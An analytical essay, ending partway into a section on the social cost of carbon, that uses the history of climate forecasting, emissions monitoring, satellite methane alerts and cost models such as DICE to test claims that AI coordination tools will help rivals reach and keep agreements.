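# Climate policy as a test of whether better models and AI coordination tools bring agreement

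## The claim about AI coordination tools and why climate policy tests it

A coordination tool is any method or system that helps parties find, make, check or keep an agreement, from a shared calendar to a satellite that counts missile silos. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect AI to supply much better ones, such as forecasters that both rivals trust, negotiators that search through thousands of possible deals, and inspectors that read secret files without leaking them. They argue that companies and governments could use these tools to reach agreements they can't reach today, including agreements about AI itself.

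The history of climate policy can test part of that expectation. Since governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, warming forecasts, emissions measurements and economic models have all improved greatly. But agreement on cutting fossil fuel use has stayed weak. The latest UN climate talks, COP31, ended in November 2026 without their intended headline pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

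### What the optimists claim

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, observe that local incentives can keep a group from an outcome every member would prefer. Their example is slowing AI development enough to be confident that it is safe. They suggest that automated negotiation would help many parties find good deals they would otherwise miss for lack of time and attention, and that automated treaty verification would help when every decision-maker would accept a deal if they could trust the others to follow it. For instance, an AI system might inspect arms and keep what it saw confidential. They also propose structured transparency, which means monitoring that answers a narrow question, such as whether anybody is building a weapon, and reveals little else.

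*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, the research group that also published Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper, describes how such tools would work. In a negotiation, each party would talk openly to its own AI delegate. The delegates would deal with a neutral mediating system, which would hear each party's private position, keep it confidential, and look for terms that all sides would approve of. For confidential monitoring, two organisations would jointly hire an AI auditor. It would read all of one organisation's data, answer the questions both sides had set, and report how far it could trust what it saw, and only the report would be kept. The *Sketches* also describe facilitation, in which a system interviews 3 to 300 people separately and redrafts a proposal until it has broad backing. In a fourth use, cheap arbitration, an AI adjudicator settles a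 dispute and releases money from escrow (funds that a third party holds until both sides have met the terms).

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the boldest version of the claim, about a period in which AI compresses perhaps a century of technological progress into a decade. It argues that mutually beneficial trades fail today because nobody discovers them, they cost too much to arrange, someone won't share private information, or someone can't credibly promise to keep their side. For example, all major countries would presumably prefer a world without biological weapons, but such a deal is very hard to verify and enforce. Large numbers of AI brokers could find the trades, privacy-preserving surveillance could check them, and commitment technologies could make the promises believable. Forethought also argues that if well-managed AI would make everyone vastly richer,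 leaders who understood this might care more about increasing total wealth than about their share of it. Greater wealth would also leave more to compensate anyone who loses.

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case. It opens with a list of failures that better tools might have prevented, and the first is that institutions "ignored climate scientists for decades". This is an awkward example because the institutions already had access to the scientists' forecasts. Better forecasts would have helped only to the extent that people failed to act because the existing ones weren't good enough.

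All of these writers see risks in the tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that small groups could use them to gain and hold power, that commitment tools could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats, and that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. Forethought mentions price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, but still judges that speeding up some versions of the tools would be good on balance. It expects diplomats to adopt the tools later than businesses do.

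Part of the appeal is practical. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that anyone can build a helpful application alone, whereas slowing down a risky technology tends to require consensus. This advantage applies to building the tool, but signing a treaty with its help still requires the other side to agree.

### Why deals fail, in a block of flats

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. For example, if twelve owners share a building with a leaking roof, one who refuses to pay for the repair will stay as dry as the rest once the others have paid.

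The evenings that go into finding a date for the meeting, comparing quotes and chasing late payers are transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, divides them into finding the right people, negotiating terms and enforcing the result, and holds that AI is already making them collapse. (Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines personal AI agents striking bargains of this sort by the million.)

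The handyman who patches the roof every winter has a vested interest in the leak, because his income depends on the present arrangement continuing. The shop on the ground floor will lose three weeks of trade while the scaffolding is up. The other owners can offer the shopkeeper a side payment, which is a transfer from those who gain by a deal to those who lose by it, in return for agreeing. When the work is done, somebody has to climb up and see whether the roofer laid the felt he billed for. Checking whether parties do what they agreed to do is called verification.

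The shopkeeper may refuse even a generous offer. Once the scaffolding is up, he has nothing left to withhold, and he may doubt that his neighbours will pay. The deal would benefit everyone, but it fails because one side cannot make a believable promise about what it will do later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a more accurate survey of the roof does not solve it.

A court can make the neighbours in a block of flats pay, but no higher authority can do the same to governments. A treaty between governments therefore generally has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep it without being compelled from outside.

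### The climate version

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays for centuries. A tonne emitted in Texas therefore warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne emitted in Dhaka. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone else. In an invented example, cutting a tonne costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, 2% of it in the country making the cut. The world gains $150 overall, but the country spends $50 to save itself $4.

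Nearly 200 governments negotiate over climate change at the COP, the yearly conference of the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The COP decides by consensus, which usually means that a decision passes when no party states an objection. It works this way because the parties never agreed on a voting rule. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the practice to the run-up to the first conference in 1995, when the draft rules would have let a two-thirds majority decide as a last resort. Oil exporters, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted on consensus for all matters of substance, while the United States and some European countries wanted it for decisions about money. Before the second conference, the UNFCCC recorded that delegates were applying all the draft rules except rule 42, on voting. Thirty years later they still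 are, and *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the parties again failed to agree on how to take decisions and postponed the item to the next session.

Consensus more often lets a handful of objectors weaken or postpone a text than block it, and it does not give every country a reliable veto. In 2010 the president of the talks overruled Bolivia's lone objection, and Depledge notes that the major climate treaties passed without a voting rule. For a test of coordination tools, the timing matters as much as the rule, because some of the states with most to lose from a strong agreement had secured their blocking position by the first conference, before most of the improvement in the tools.

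### The order of events

Anyone who expects AI tools to make agreement possible later is assuming, often without saying so, that events will happen in a particular order. First, AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, become a large part of the economy. Firms, investors and governments come to depend on the income from them and want to keep it. Then better coordination tools arrive, and the parties use them to agree on rules they could not agree on before.

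Climate policy challenges the final step of the claim, that better tools lead to agreement, when strong interests are already in place. The world economy ran on coal, oil and gas long before anyone had a good climate model. Climate policy is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the tools came before such interests formed.

The Forethought papers do not defend that order, and in places they argue against it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up helpful applications because getting a risk-reducing capability slightly sooner might mean having it before the danger it addresses arrives. Forethought also rejects leaving every problem except AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) to later, smarter systems. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent help might not speed up the process much. People who see that AI is about to make them powerful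 will work to stay powerful.

The paper's example is a promise between the United States and China that whichever "wins the race" to superintelligence will share the benefits. Before the race is over, a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a cautious government than a 20% chance of all of it. Once it's over, the winner has everything and no reason to share it. A very reliable forecast of the winner would presumably undermine the deal just as much.

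### From information to agreement

At least five things have to happen for tools to bring agreement. The parties need roughly the same beliefs about the problem. Somebody has to find terms that would leave enough of them better off. The parties need a way to check on each other. Those with the power to block the deal have to be willing to sign it, and then they have to keep to it after it becomes a burden. Climate policy has had some kind of tool for each of these steps, and the AI literature proposes a counterpart to each.

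| Link | Climate tool | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | Climate models and forecasts of warming | AI forecasters with public track records |
| A known bargain | Models that join the economy, emissions and warming to compare policies | Automated negotiation and facilitation |
| Verification | National emissions reports, satellites | AI treaty inspectors, confidential monitoring |
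| Willingness to sign | Estimates of avoided damage, climate finance as a side payment | Better-aimed side payments, a much larger pie |
| Keeping the deal | Public reporting and regular reviews | Arbitration with escrow, automated enforcement |

The closest match is in the top row. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a service that people would query like a search engine and that would return probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters. Climate science has offered governments something similar on one subject for decades. Governments may not listen, though, and Forethought concedes the same about AI, noting that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty, acquaintance and ideology.

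The AI proposals in the bottom row go well beyond anything climate negotiators have had. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries set their own targets and relies on public reports to keep them under pressure. In Carbon Brief's *COP experts*, a collection of views from 16 specialists, the political scientist Jennifer Allan objects that "transparency is not the same as accountability". An adjudicator that could release or withhold money would go further than public reports. But Forethought says its arbitration tools work only if the legal system enforces their rulings or the contract enforces itself, and there is mostly no legal system that can enforce rulings between states.

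That leaves willingness to sign, where the tools are thinnest. Some made-up numbers show how much can hang on it. Give each link a probability of holding, on condition that the links before it have held. The chance of a lasting agreement is then the product of all five:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If willingness to sign (p₄) is 0.1 and the other four probabilities are 0.5, P is about 0.6%. If the tools made the first three links (beliefs, bargain and verification) certain, P would rise to 5%. Agreement would then be eight times as likely, but there would still be a 95% chance of failure.

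Optimists can reasonably reply that the links affect one another. Some governments refuse to sign only because they expect the others to cheat, so better verification would give them a reason to sign. If that described most of the parties, p₄ might rise to 0.8 and P to 40%. But other governments and firms would lose from the deal even if everybody complied. Better verification gives them no new reason to sign, and may give them a reason to fight harder, since the limits would actually constrain them. They need a side payment that they trust will arrive.

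A lot therefore depends on which sort of party is blocking agreement. Kaveh Guilanpour of the Centre for Climate and Energy Solutions, another of the specialists in that Carbon Brief collection, thinks the biggest barriers to the climate talks are in the underlying politics and that no change to the process can make up for them. This is one practitioner's judgement, but if it's right, it suggests that some parties would object however good the monitoring was.

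### What a single case can show

One long period of improving information and weak agreement can refute the strong claim that good information is sufficient for agreement. The more modest claim, that better tools make agreement more likely, is much harder to refute, because nobody can rerun the years since 1992 without climate models and see how much worse things would have gone. The eightfold improvement in the example above would look like failure to an outside observer.

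The outcome alone doesn't show what caused it either. Climate policy combines free riding among almost 200 states, wealthy industries with a lot to lose, a consensus rule, and damage that arrives decades after the emissions that caused it. Any two of these might have been enough to cause the poor outcome. People also choose climate as an example because it has gone badly. Someone who started with the treaty that protects the ozone layer would get the opposite impression, so the comparison has to include successes too.

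A single case is more useful for showing what happened at each step between better tools and agreement. It can show whether governments that had complained about cheating dropped their objections when monitoring improved or found new ones, and whether anyone offered more once models estimated the cost of the damage. These findings can carry over to AI even though the overall result cannot, but only as far as the two situations are alike. Two differences favour the optimists. There are few leading AI developers compared with the parties to the climate convention, and some of the proposed tools would enforce a deal as well as inform it. But a company's income from AI agents can grow in a few years to a size that took the oil industry decades to reach, and the tools would have to arrive before then.

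## How climate forecasts and emissions monitoring improved

Climate policy can test the value of better tools only if the tools improved, and on the whole they did. For a given path of emissions, scientists can now project the world's average temperature decades ahead with good accuracy, and satellites can find a large methane leak within days. But progress is uneven, and governments still calculate most of the emissions they report from fuel and livestock statistics instead of measuring them.

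### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air would cause. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million (ppm) warms the planet about as much as going from 560 to 1,120. This gives a rule of thumb:

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

Here S is the climate sensitivity, C is the current concentration and C₀ is the starting concentration. The air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide before industrialisation and holds about 425 ppm today. The ratio is 1.52 and its base-2 logarithm is 0.60, so the increase so far has 60% of the effect of a doubling. If S is 3°C, today's carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 1.8°C on its own.

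The 1.8°C is more than the human-caused warming so far, which the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* puts at 1.37°C in 2025. The two numbers measure different things. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so part of the 1.8°C is still to come. Methane and other gases add warming that the formula leaves out, while particles from burning coal and oil cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

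In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney used the few early climate models available to estimate climate sensitivity at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave the same range of 1.5–4.5°C in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the bottom to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. The range didn't shrink much until 2021, when the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The IPCC gives the true value at least a two-in-three chance of lying in that range. At today's CO2 concentration, Charney's range implies 0.9–2.7°C of eventual warming, and the 2021 range implies 1.5–2.4°C.

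The range stayed wide for forty years because of feedbacks. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Suppose that feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming. That further warming sets off feedbacks of its own, and the total comes to

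S = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

S is 2.4°C if f is 0.5, 3°C if f is 0.6, and 4°C if f is 0.7. A small error in f makes a big difference to S, especially at the top of the range, which is why high values of S were so hard to rule out.

Clouds caused most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Low clouds reflect sunlight, and whether they thin out as the sea warms depends on air movements much smaller than a model's grid squares. Even with faster computers, newer models still produced different cloud responses. The past century's warming didn't settle the question either, because nobody knew how much particle pollution had held temperatures down. High sensitivity with a lot of cooling from pollution fitted the temperature record about as well as low sensitivity with a little.

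Scientists narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, by combining different kinds of evidence. In 2020 a large group led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood used the physics of clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Each kind of evidence alone is consistent with a wide range of values, but their errors have mostly different causes, and few values fit all three. The IPCC's 2021 range is based largely on this approach.

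Researchers still disagree about the upper and lower ends of the range for climate sensitivity. The newsletter writer justdean, in *Climate Sensitivity*, describes how Cooper and colleagues (2024) re-examined the last ice age and got a range of 2.1–4.1°C after correcting for the way the geography of warming changes the strength of the feedbacks. Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that models with low sensitivity don't reproduce how fast the Earth has been accumulating heat since 2001, but Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) interpret the same observations differently. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, arrive at an estimate centred on 3.00°C, the same central value as Charney's panel. Their correction relies on a statistical relationship that is strong in the latest generation of climate models and almost absent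 in the one before, so it doesn't justify giving the estimate to two decimal places.

Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, even though the estimated range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was still as wide as it had been in 1979. That uncertainty may have given reluctant governments a respectable reason to promise little.

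### How the old projections turned out

Nobody can observe climate sensitivity directly. A harder test of the models is to compare decades-old projections with the temperatures that followed, which modellers could not have tuned their models to fit. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017. A projection passed if its warming trend was statistically indistinguishable from the observed one.

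Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

Some of the failures had little to do with climate physics. To project warming, modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and 8 of the 17 projections assumed a heating effect (called forcing) that turned out clearly too strong or too weak. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test comparing projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Suppose a model projected 0.5°C of warming from one unit of forcing, but actual forcing was 0.8 units and the world warmed by 0.4°C. The projection was too high, but the model was right about the warming per unit of forcing. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this test.

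This is a good record, with some qualifications. The 17 projections aren't independent, since three come from a single 1988 model run under different emissions assumptions. A few of the 1970s projections were also lucky. They ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made their warming too strong, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too weak, but the two errors roughly cancelled. Global average temperature is also about the easiest thing to predict. A finance minister cares more about harvests and floods at home, and models are much less reliable at predicting regional rainfall.

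Climate models can't predict future emissions, which depend on what people decide to do, so modellers have to assume them. Those assumptions are still changing. bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reports that the highest of the standard scenarios now reaches 3.3°C by 2100, down from 4.6°C, while the new medium scenario still crosses 2°C around 2050. A forecaster that helped rivals reach a treaty would face the same difficulty, because much of what each side would want to know is how the other will behave.

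### Counting emissions

For fossil fuels, a national inventory is mostly multiplication. If a power station burns a million tonnes of coal and each tonne gives off about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country reports 2.4 million tonnes. The multiplier is called an emission factor. The method works well because burning doesn't destroy the carbon in the fuel, and companies keep careful records of the fuel they buy and sell. In countries with good statistics, the error is around 5%.

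Estimating emissions with standard factors works much less well for methane, which causes roughly a third of current warming. Most methane from oil and gas comes from leaks, vents and flares that have gone out, and one broken valve can release more than hundreds of working ones. A standard factor per barrel misses this. The UN Environment Programme's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) describes Colombia's inventory, which put the country's methane at 2.6 million tonnes in 2018 and relied mostly on generic factors. More than half of that methane comes from cattle digestion. If a country multiplies its number of cows by a fixed figure, its reported total will not change when a farmer halves a herd's methane by changing the feed.

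Forests raise another problem, which better instruments can't fix because it comes from differing definitions. Countries generally credit themselves with all the carbon their managed forests absorb, whereas global carbon models treat much of that uptake as natural. The difference is several billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Measuring the air avoids this bookkeeping. Stations such as the one on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which began its record in 1958, track carbon dioxide to within a fraction of a part per million, so nobody can hide a rise in the global total. But the air mixes, so finding out who emitted what means running a weather model backwards from the measurements to the likely sources. This works better for methane than for carbon dioxide, because plants and soils exchange more than ten times as much carbon dioxide with the air each year as burning fuel releases. The Salata Institute's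 *An audit from orbit* (2026) reports that satellite data suggest some countries miscount their methane, and UNEP plans to supply regular national estimates of this kind.

Closer measurements have found some large gaps between measured and reported emissions. UNEP commissioned flights over Hail Creek, an Australian coal mine whose operator calculated its methane emissions from a state-wide factor. The researchers found three to eight times as much methane as the operator had reported. They had only five days of measurements over two years and assumed those days were typical, but the operator has since revised its figure upwards. UNEP says regional studies consistently find under-reporting by the fossil fuel industry, though nobody yet knows how large it is worldwide.

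The measurements also have errors. In 2024, 15 commercial and academic teams took part in a blind test at an industrial site in Pau, France, where the organisers released known amounts of methane for the teams to estimate. Most teams reliably detected the gas, but their estimates of the quantity varied widely, mainly because of trouble with the wind, which determines how quickly a plume spreads.

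### What satellites can and cannot detect

Some satellites scan the whole planet for methane at low resolution and identify regions where the gas is building up. Others photograph a small area in detail, with pixels about 30 metres across, and can trace a plume to a particular facility. Methane-sensing satellites detect leaks with 92–100% accuracy on clear days, according to a *Nature* study cited in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026).

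Satellites still miss small methane leaks. Their detection threshold is about 100 kilograms an hour, so a well that leaked 90 kilograms an hour all year would release almost 800 tonnes undetected. Cloud, snow, mountains and open sea make detection harder, and most of the satellites pass over at around noon, so they miss brief releases at other times. Satellites can also fail. MethaneSAT, built specifically to monitor methane, lost contact with the ground in mid-2025, but UNEP's system kept working because it uses many satellites.

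Carbon dioxide is harder to monitor than methane. The air already contains about 200 times as much of it, and the plume from even a large coal plant raises the amount in the air above the plant by well under 1%. NASA's OCO-2 satellite has measured the output of some individual power stations when it happened to pass over them in good conditions, but this is far from enough to check a country's total emissions. Europe's CO2M, which is designed to measure human emissions of carbon dioxide, was still listed as a future mission in UNEP's 2025 list of satellites.

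Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies that former US vice-president Al Gore helped to found, gets around this by estimating activity. Its software searches satellite images for signs that a plant is running, such as steam from a cooling tower, then multiplies the estimated output by an emission factor. This gives figures for hundreds of millions of sites without asking governments for them. The method independently checks how much a plant runs, but is a weaker check on its emissions per unit of output, because it often uses the same kind of emission factor that governments use. Where the images show nothing useful, it uses averages.

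### What the Paris rules require

The Paris Agreement requires some of this reporting. Each country must submit an emissions inventory that follows IPCC methods and report its progress towards the target it set itself. These reports are due every two years, starting at the end of 2024. Rich countries must also report the climate finance they provide. Outside experts review each report, and other governments can then question the country about it. Developing countries get some leeway if they lack the capacity, while the poorest countries and small island states can report at their discretion.

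The experts can point out gaps and recommend better methods, but the rules forbid them to judge whether a country's target is adequate. Missing the target carries no penalty. A compliance committee can take up the case of a country that fails to submit a report, but the treaty requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". An inventory that relies on generic factors can comply with the rules even if an aircraft has measured several times as much methane as the inventory lists.

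### Who answers the satellite alerts

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which began as a pilot in 2023, goes further than the Paris reports because it tells a government about a particular leak while there is still time to fix it. The International Energy Agency's guide *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes how it works. An AI model scans new satellite images for possible plumes, and at least two human experts check each candidate. Analysts match the plume to a facility and its likely operator, then email the government the coordinates, time, estimated emission rate and pictures, usually within a week. UNEP publishes the finding thirty days later.

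For a government, then, the service is free, specific and quick, and the fix is often cheap. In Kazakhstan, workers without specialised equipment found a leaking valve with soap foam and replaced it. In Libya, wind had blown out a flare and the operator relit it. Here is how often governments and companies replied:

| Date | Share of alerts answered | Sources fixed since launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1% | 6 |
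| Autumn 2025 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | 13% | More than 40 |
| November 2026 | No new figure | 46 |

The rise in the response rate from 1% to 12% is real progress, but probably less than it looks. During 2025 UNEP switched from sending an alert for every plume to sending one for every source, so one reply may now cover what used to be several alerts. The rate hardly moved after that. In June 2026, UNEP (2026) counted more than 5,000 alerts and only ten countries that had answered at least 80% of theirs. It wants to raise the response rate to 80% by 2030.

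A reply doesn't have to include a repair, either. It only means that someone investigated and sent back information. In *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) report that UNEP had notified countries of more than 1,500 oil and gas sources, received feedback on about 170 and confirmed repairs at nearly 25, or less than 2% of the sources. They say this is because most of the plumes with feedback came from short, permitted events, such as planned maintenance and emergency releases. Other repairs will take months or years. This is a fair defence of the operators that replied, but it may not apply to the rest, since an operator with a good excuse has more reason to reply than one without.

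In some countries, failure to act on methane alerts may be closer to an oversight than a choice, although UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, says that inaction "is not an oversight — it is a choice". According to the IEA, countries that have named an official to receive the alerts respond for nearly a third of their sources, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts but named nobody. In those 14, alerts go to the country's representative at UNEP, in the hope that they will reach someone who can call the operator. Countries that name an official are probably keener to begin with, so the appointment can't explain the whole difference. Still, Yemen answers all its alerts despite having no methane detectors of its own, and it has shut down fields when repairs failed. An optimist about AI tools could reasonably see the unanswered alerts as a problem of transaction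 costs, which software might help solve by finding the right engineer.

Repairing large methane sources is worthwhile. UNEP announced at COP31 that the total stopped had reached 46, and EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026) equates the climate benefit to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. In May 2026, when the count was 41, Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* reported that those sources had released 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023, or just under 0.4 million tonnes a year. As a rough comparison, satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024 alone.

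### Where a rule or a buyer stands behind the measurement

Monitoring has changed behavior more reliably where someone could act on the findings. Argentina's constitution gives its provinces ownership of their natural resources, and provincial officials have answered every emissions alert they have received. In Neuquén province, an alert led to an inspection, which found that the operator had been venting unburnt gas and reporting otherwise. The company promised maintenance under pressure from the authorities. Satellites have since detected a working flare at the site and no more plumes.

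Hail Creek is a larger example of the same thing. Australia already required mines to report their methane, so the government had a rule it could change when measurements cast doubt on the state-wide factor. It is now phasing out reporting based on that factor, and UNEP says the flights support this decision. The government has also asked an independent panel how to use atmospheric measurements in future.

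In the United States, Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that operates methane satellites, sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies running large sources in 13 states. About half replied, Colman and colleagues report, a far higher rate than UNEP's alerts receive globally. Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren, attributes the lack of response from the other half to differences in state incentives and penalties, a shortage of staff and the lack of a national policy. California is the only state that uses satellites to enforce methane rules. The comparison with UNEP is loose, however, because these notices came from a different sender and went to companies in a rich country, which may explain the higher response rate as much as any law does.

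Buyers can have a similar effect. UNEP also runs a voluntary partnership in which oil and gas companies agree to replace generic emission factors with real measurements. It had 153 members in 2025 and 164 by November 2026, and they produce 43% of the world's oil and gas. Companies had a commercial reason to join, because the European Union was preparing to require methane reports from producers and later to restrict imports from the most polluting gas fields. Membership means only that a company has agreed to measure its emissions, but measuring does reveal leaks, which the company can fix and so have more gas to sell.

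That pressure is now weakening. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying its reporting rules by a year and letting member states suspend the penalties, and the European Parliament voted for a three-year delay. Both moves followed industry lobbying during an energy crisis. In the same month, near Lubbock, Texas, President Trump announced the end of the Biden administration's methane rules, days after a satellite had detected a large plume from wells in the area. Antoine Halff, co-founder of the methane-tracking firm Kayrros, told Colman and colleagues that the push to certify low-methane gas seems to be fading. He blames uncertain markets and worries about energy security.

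## Cost models and negotiation simulators

A government that knows how much it emits still has to decide how much to spend on emitting less. Economists have built models to answer that question since about 1990. Other researchers have built simulators that show negotiators, or students playing negotiators, how much warming a set of promises would lead to. Both kinds of tool could help parties find terms that leave enough of them better off, which is the second link in the chain from information to agreement.

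### How DICE works

An integrated assessment model joins the economy, emissions and warming so that its users can compare policies. The best known is DICE, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics largely for this work. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the current version. It advances in five-year steps, and each step goes round the same loop:

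1. Workers and capital produce the world's output.
2. Output produces emissions, though less per dollar as technology improves, and less again if governments require cuts.
3. Emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, which warms the planet. The climate sensitivity in DICE is 3°C.
4. Warming destroys part of the output.
5. People consume some of the remainder, spend some on cutting emissions (abatement) and invest the rest, which determines how much they can produce at the next step.

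Economists call the equation for step 4 the damage function. In DICE it is a simple curve:

share of output lost = 0.00344 × T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, so 3°C costs 3.1% of output and 4.5°C costs 7%. Of that 3.1%, Barrage and Nordhaus took 1.6 points from published damage studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points. They added the other 0.5 points on their own judgement, to cover what the studies leave out.

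Abatement has a cost curve too:

share of output spent = k × m^2.6

Here m is the fraction of emissions cut and k is the cost of cutting all of them. In DICE, k was 11% of world output in 2020 and falls to 2.7% by 2100. Because of the exponent, cutting emissions in half costs about a sixth as much as eliminating them.

The computer then searches for the path of cuts that gives the highest total welfare over the coming centuries. Here is how that path compares with some others:

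| Policy | Output lost to warming in 2100 | Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Gain over current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 4.4% | About $12 | – |
| Paris pledges, extended to 2100 | 3.1% | $63 | $85 trillion |
| Highest welfare | 2.3% | $115 | $120 trillion |
| Warming limited to 2°C | 1.4% | $200 | $107 trillion |

In Nordhaus's model, the path with the highest welfare still warms the planet by 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. Environmentalists have often attacked him for results like this. But limiting warming to 2°C raises welfare almost as much, so choosing between the two paths matters far less than following one of them.

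These gains depend on every country taking part from 2025 and charging the same price for carbon, an assumption that Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call "highly optimistic". DICE therefore assumes the agreement that the UN talks have failed to produce. It is good evidence that there is something to bargain over, but it treats the world as a single economy, so it doesn't show a Saudi negotiator how much of the $120 trillion Saudi Arabia would get. A sister model, RICE, divides the world into regions. In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) knew of no integrated assessment model that represented how policymakers react to climate damage.

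### What a dollar in a hundred years is worth

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage later, so a modeller needs a way to compare the two. The standard method is discounting. As *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains, at an interest rate of 3% a loan of £100 costs £103 to repay a year later, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. For climate policy, economists usually set the rate with this rule:

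r = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, or how much less someone's welfare counts for each year further in the future they live. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The last parameter, η, is inequality aversion, which determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

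In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. He used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus was using a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which give 5.5%. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Its value today is

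$1,000 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰ = $249 at Stern's rate

$1,000 ÷ 1.055¹⁰⁰ = $5 at Nordhaus's rate

Stern would therefore spend up to $249 today to prevent the damage, and Nordhaus would spend up to $5. They could differ by this factor of about 50 even if they agreed on every prediction about future floods and harvests.

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's conclusions depended decisively on a near-zero rate of time preference and wouldn't hold under more conventional assumptions. Nordhaus chooses his parameters to match the returns that investors actually get. If other investments earn 5.5% a year, $5 invested today would grow to more than $1,000 in a century, which our descendants could use to repair the climate damage. Stern sees no ethical reason to count people for less because they were born later, and he sets the rate of time preference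 at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. His supporters can also point out that nobody has set up a fund for our descendants, and that people saving for their own retirement aren't expressing a view about strangers a century from now.

Better forecasts could settle only part of this. If Stern and Nordhaus both learned for certain that consumption would grow by 2% a year, Stern's rate would rise to 2.1% and his $249 would fall to $125, but Nordhaus's figure would stay at $5. If they learned it would grow by 1.3%, Stern's figure would stay at $249 and Nordhaus's would rise to $18. The remaining gap, a factor of 14 to 26, comes entirely from δ and η. No measurement can determine how much a person born in 2100 ought to count, but market data can move people who think the market rate is the right one to use, and Barrage and Nordhaus now start at 4.5% and let the rate decline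 over time.

The choice of η also matters for bargaining. A high η makes future damage count for less, because our descendants will probably be richer than we are. Applied between countries today, it would make losses to poor people count for more. With an η of 2, a dollar lost by someone ten times poorer counts a hundred times as much. DICE adds up the output of the whole world without this adjustment, so a delegate from Bangladesh could accept the climate science and still have a principled reason to reject DICE's numbers.

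### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, modellers in effect run DICE twice, adding an extra tonne the second time, and discount the consumption the world loses as a result.

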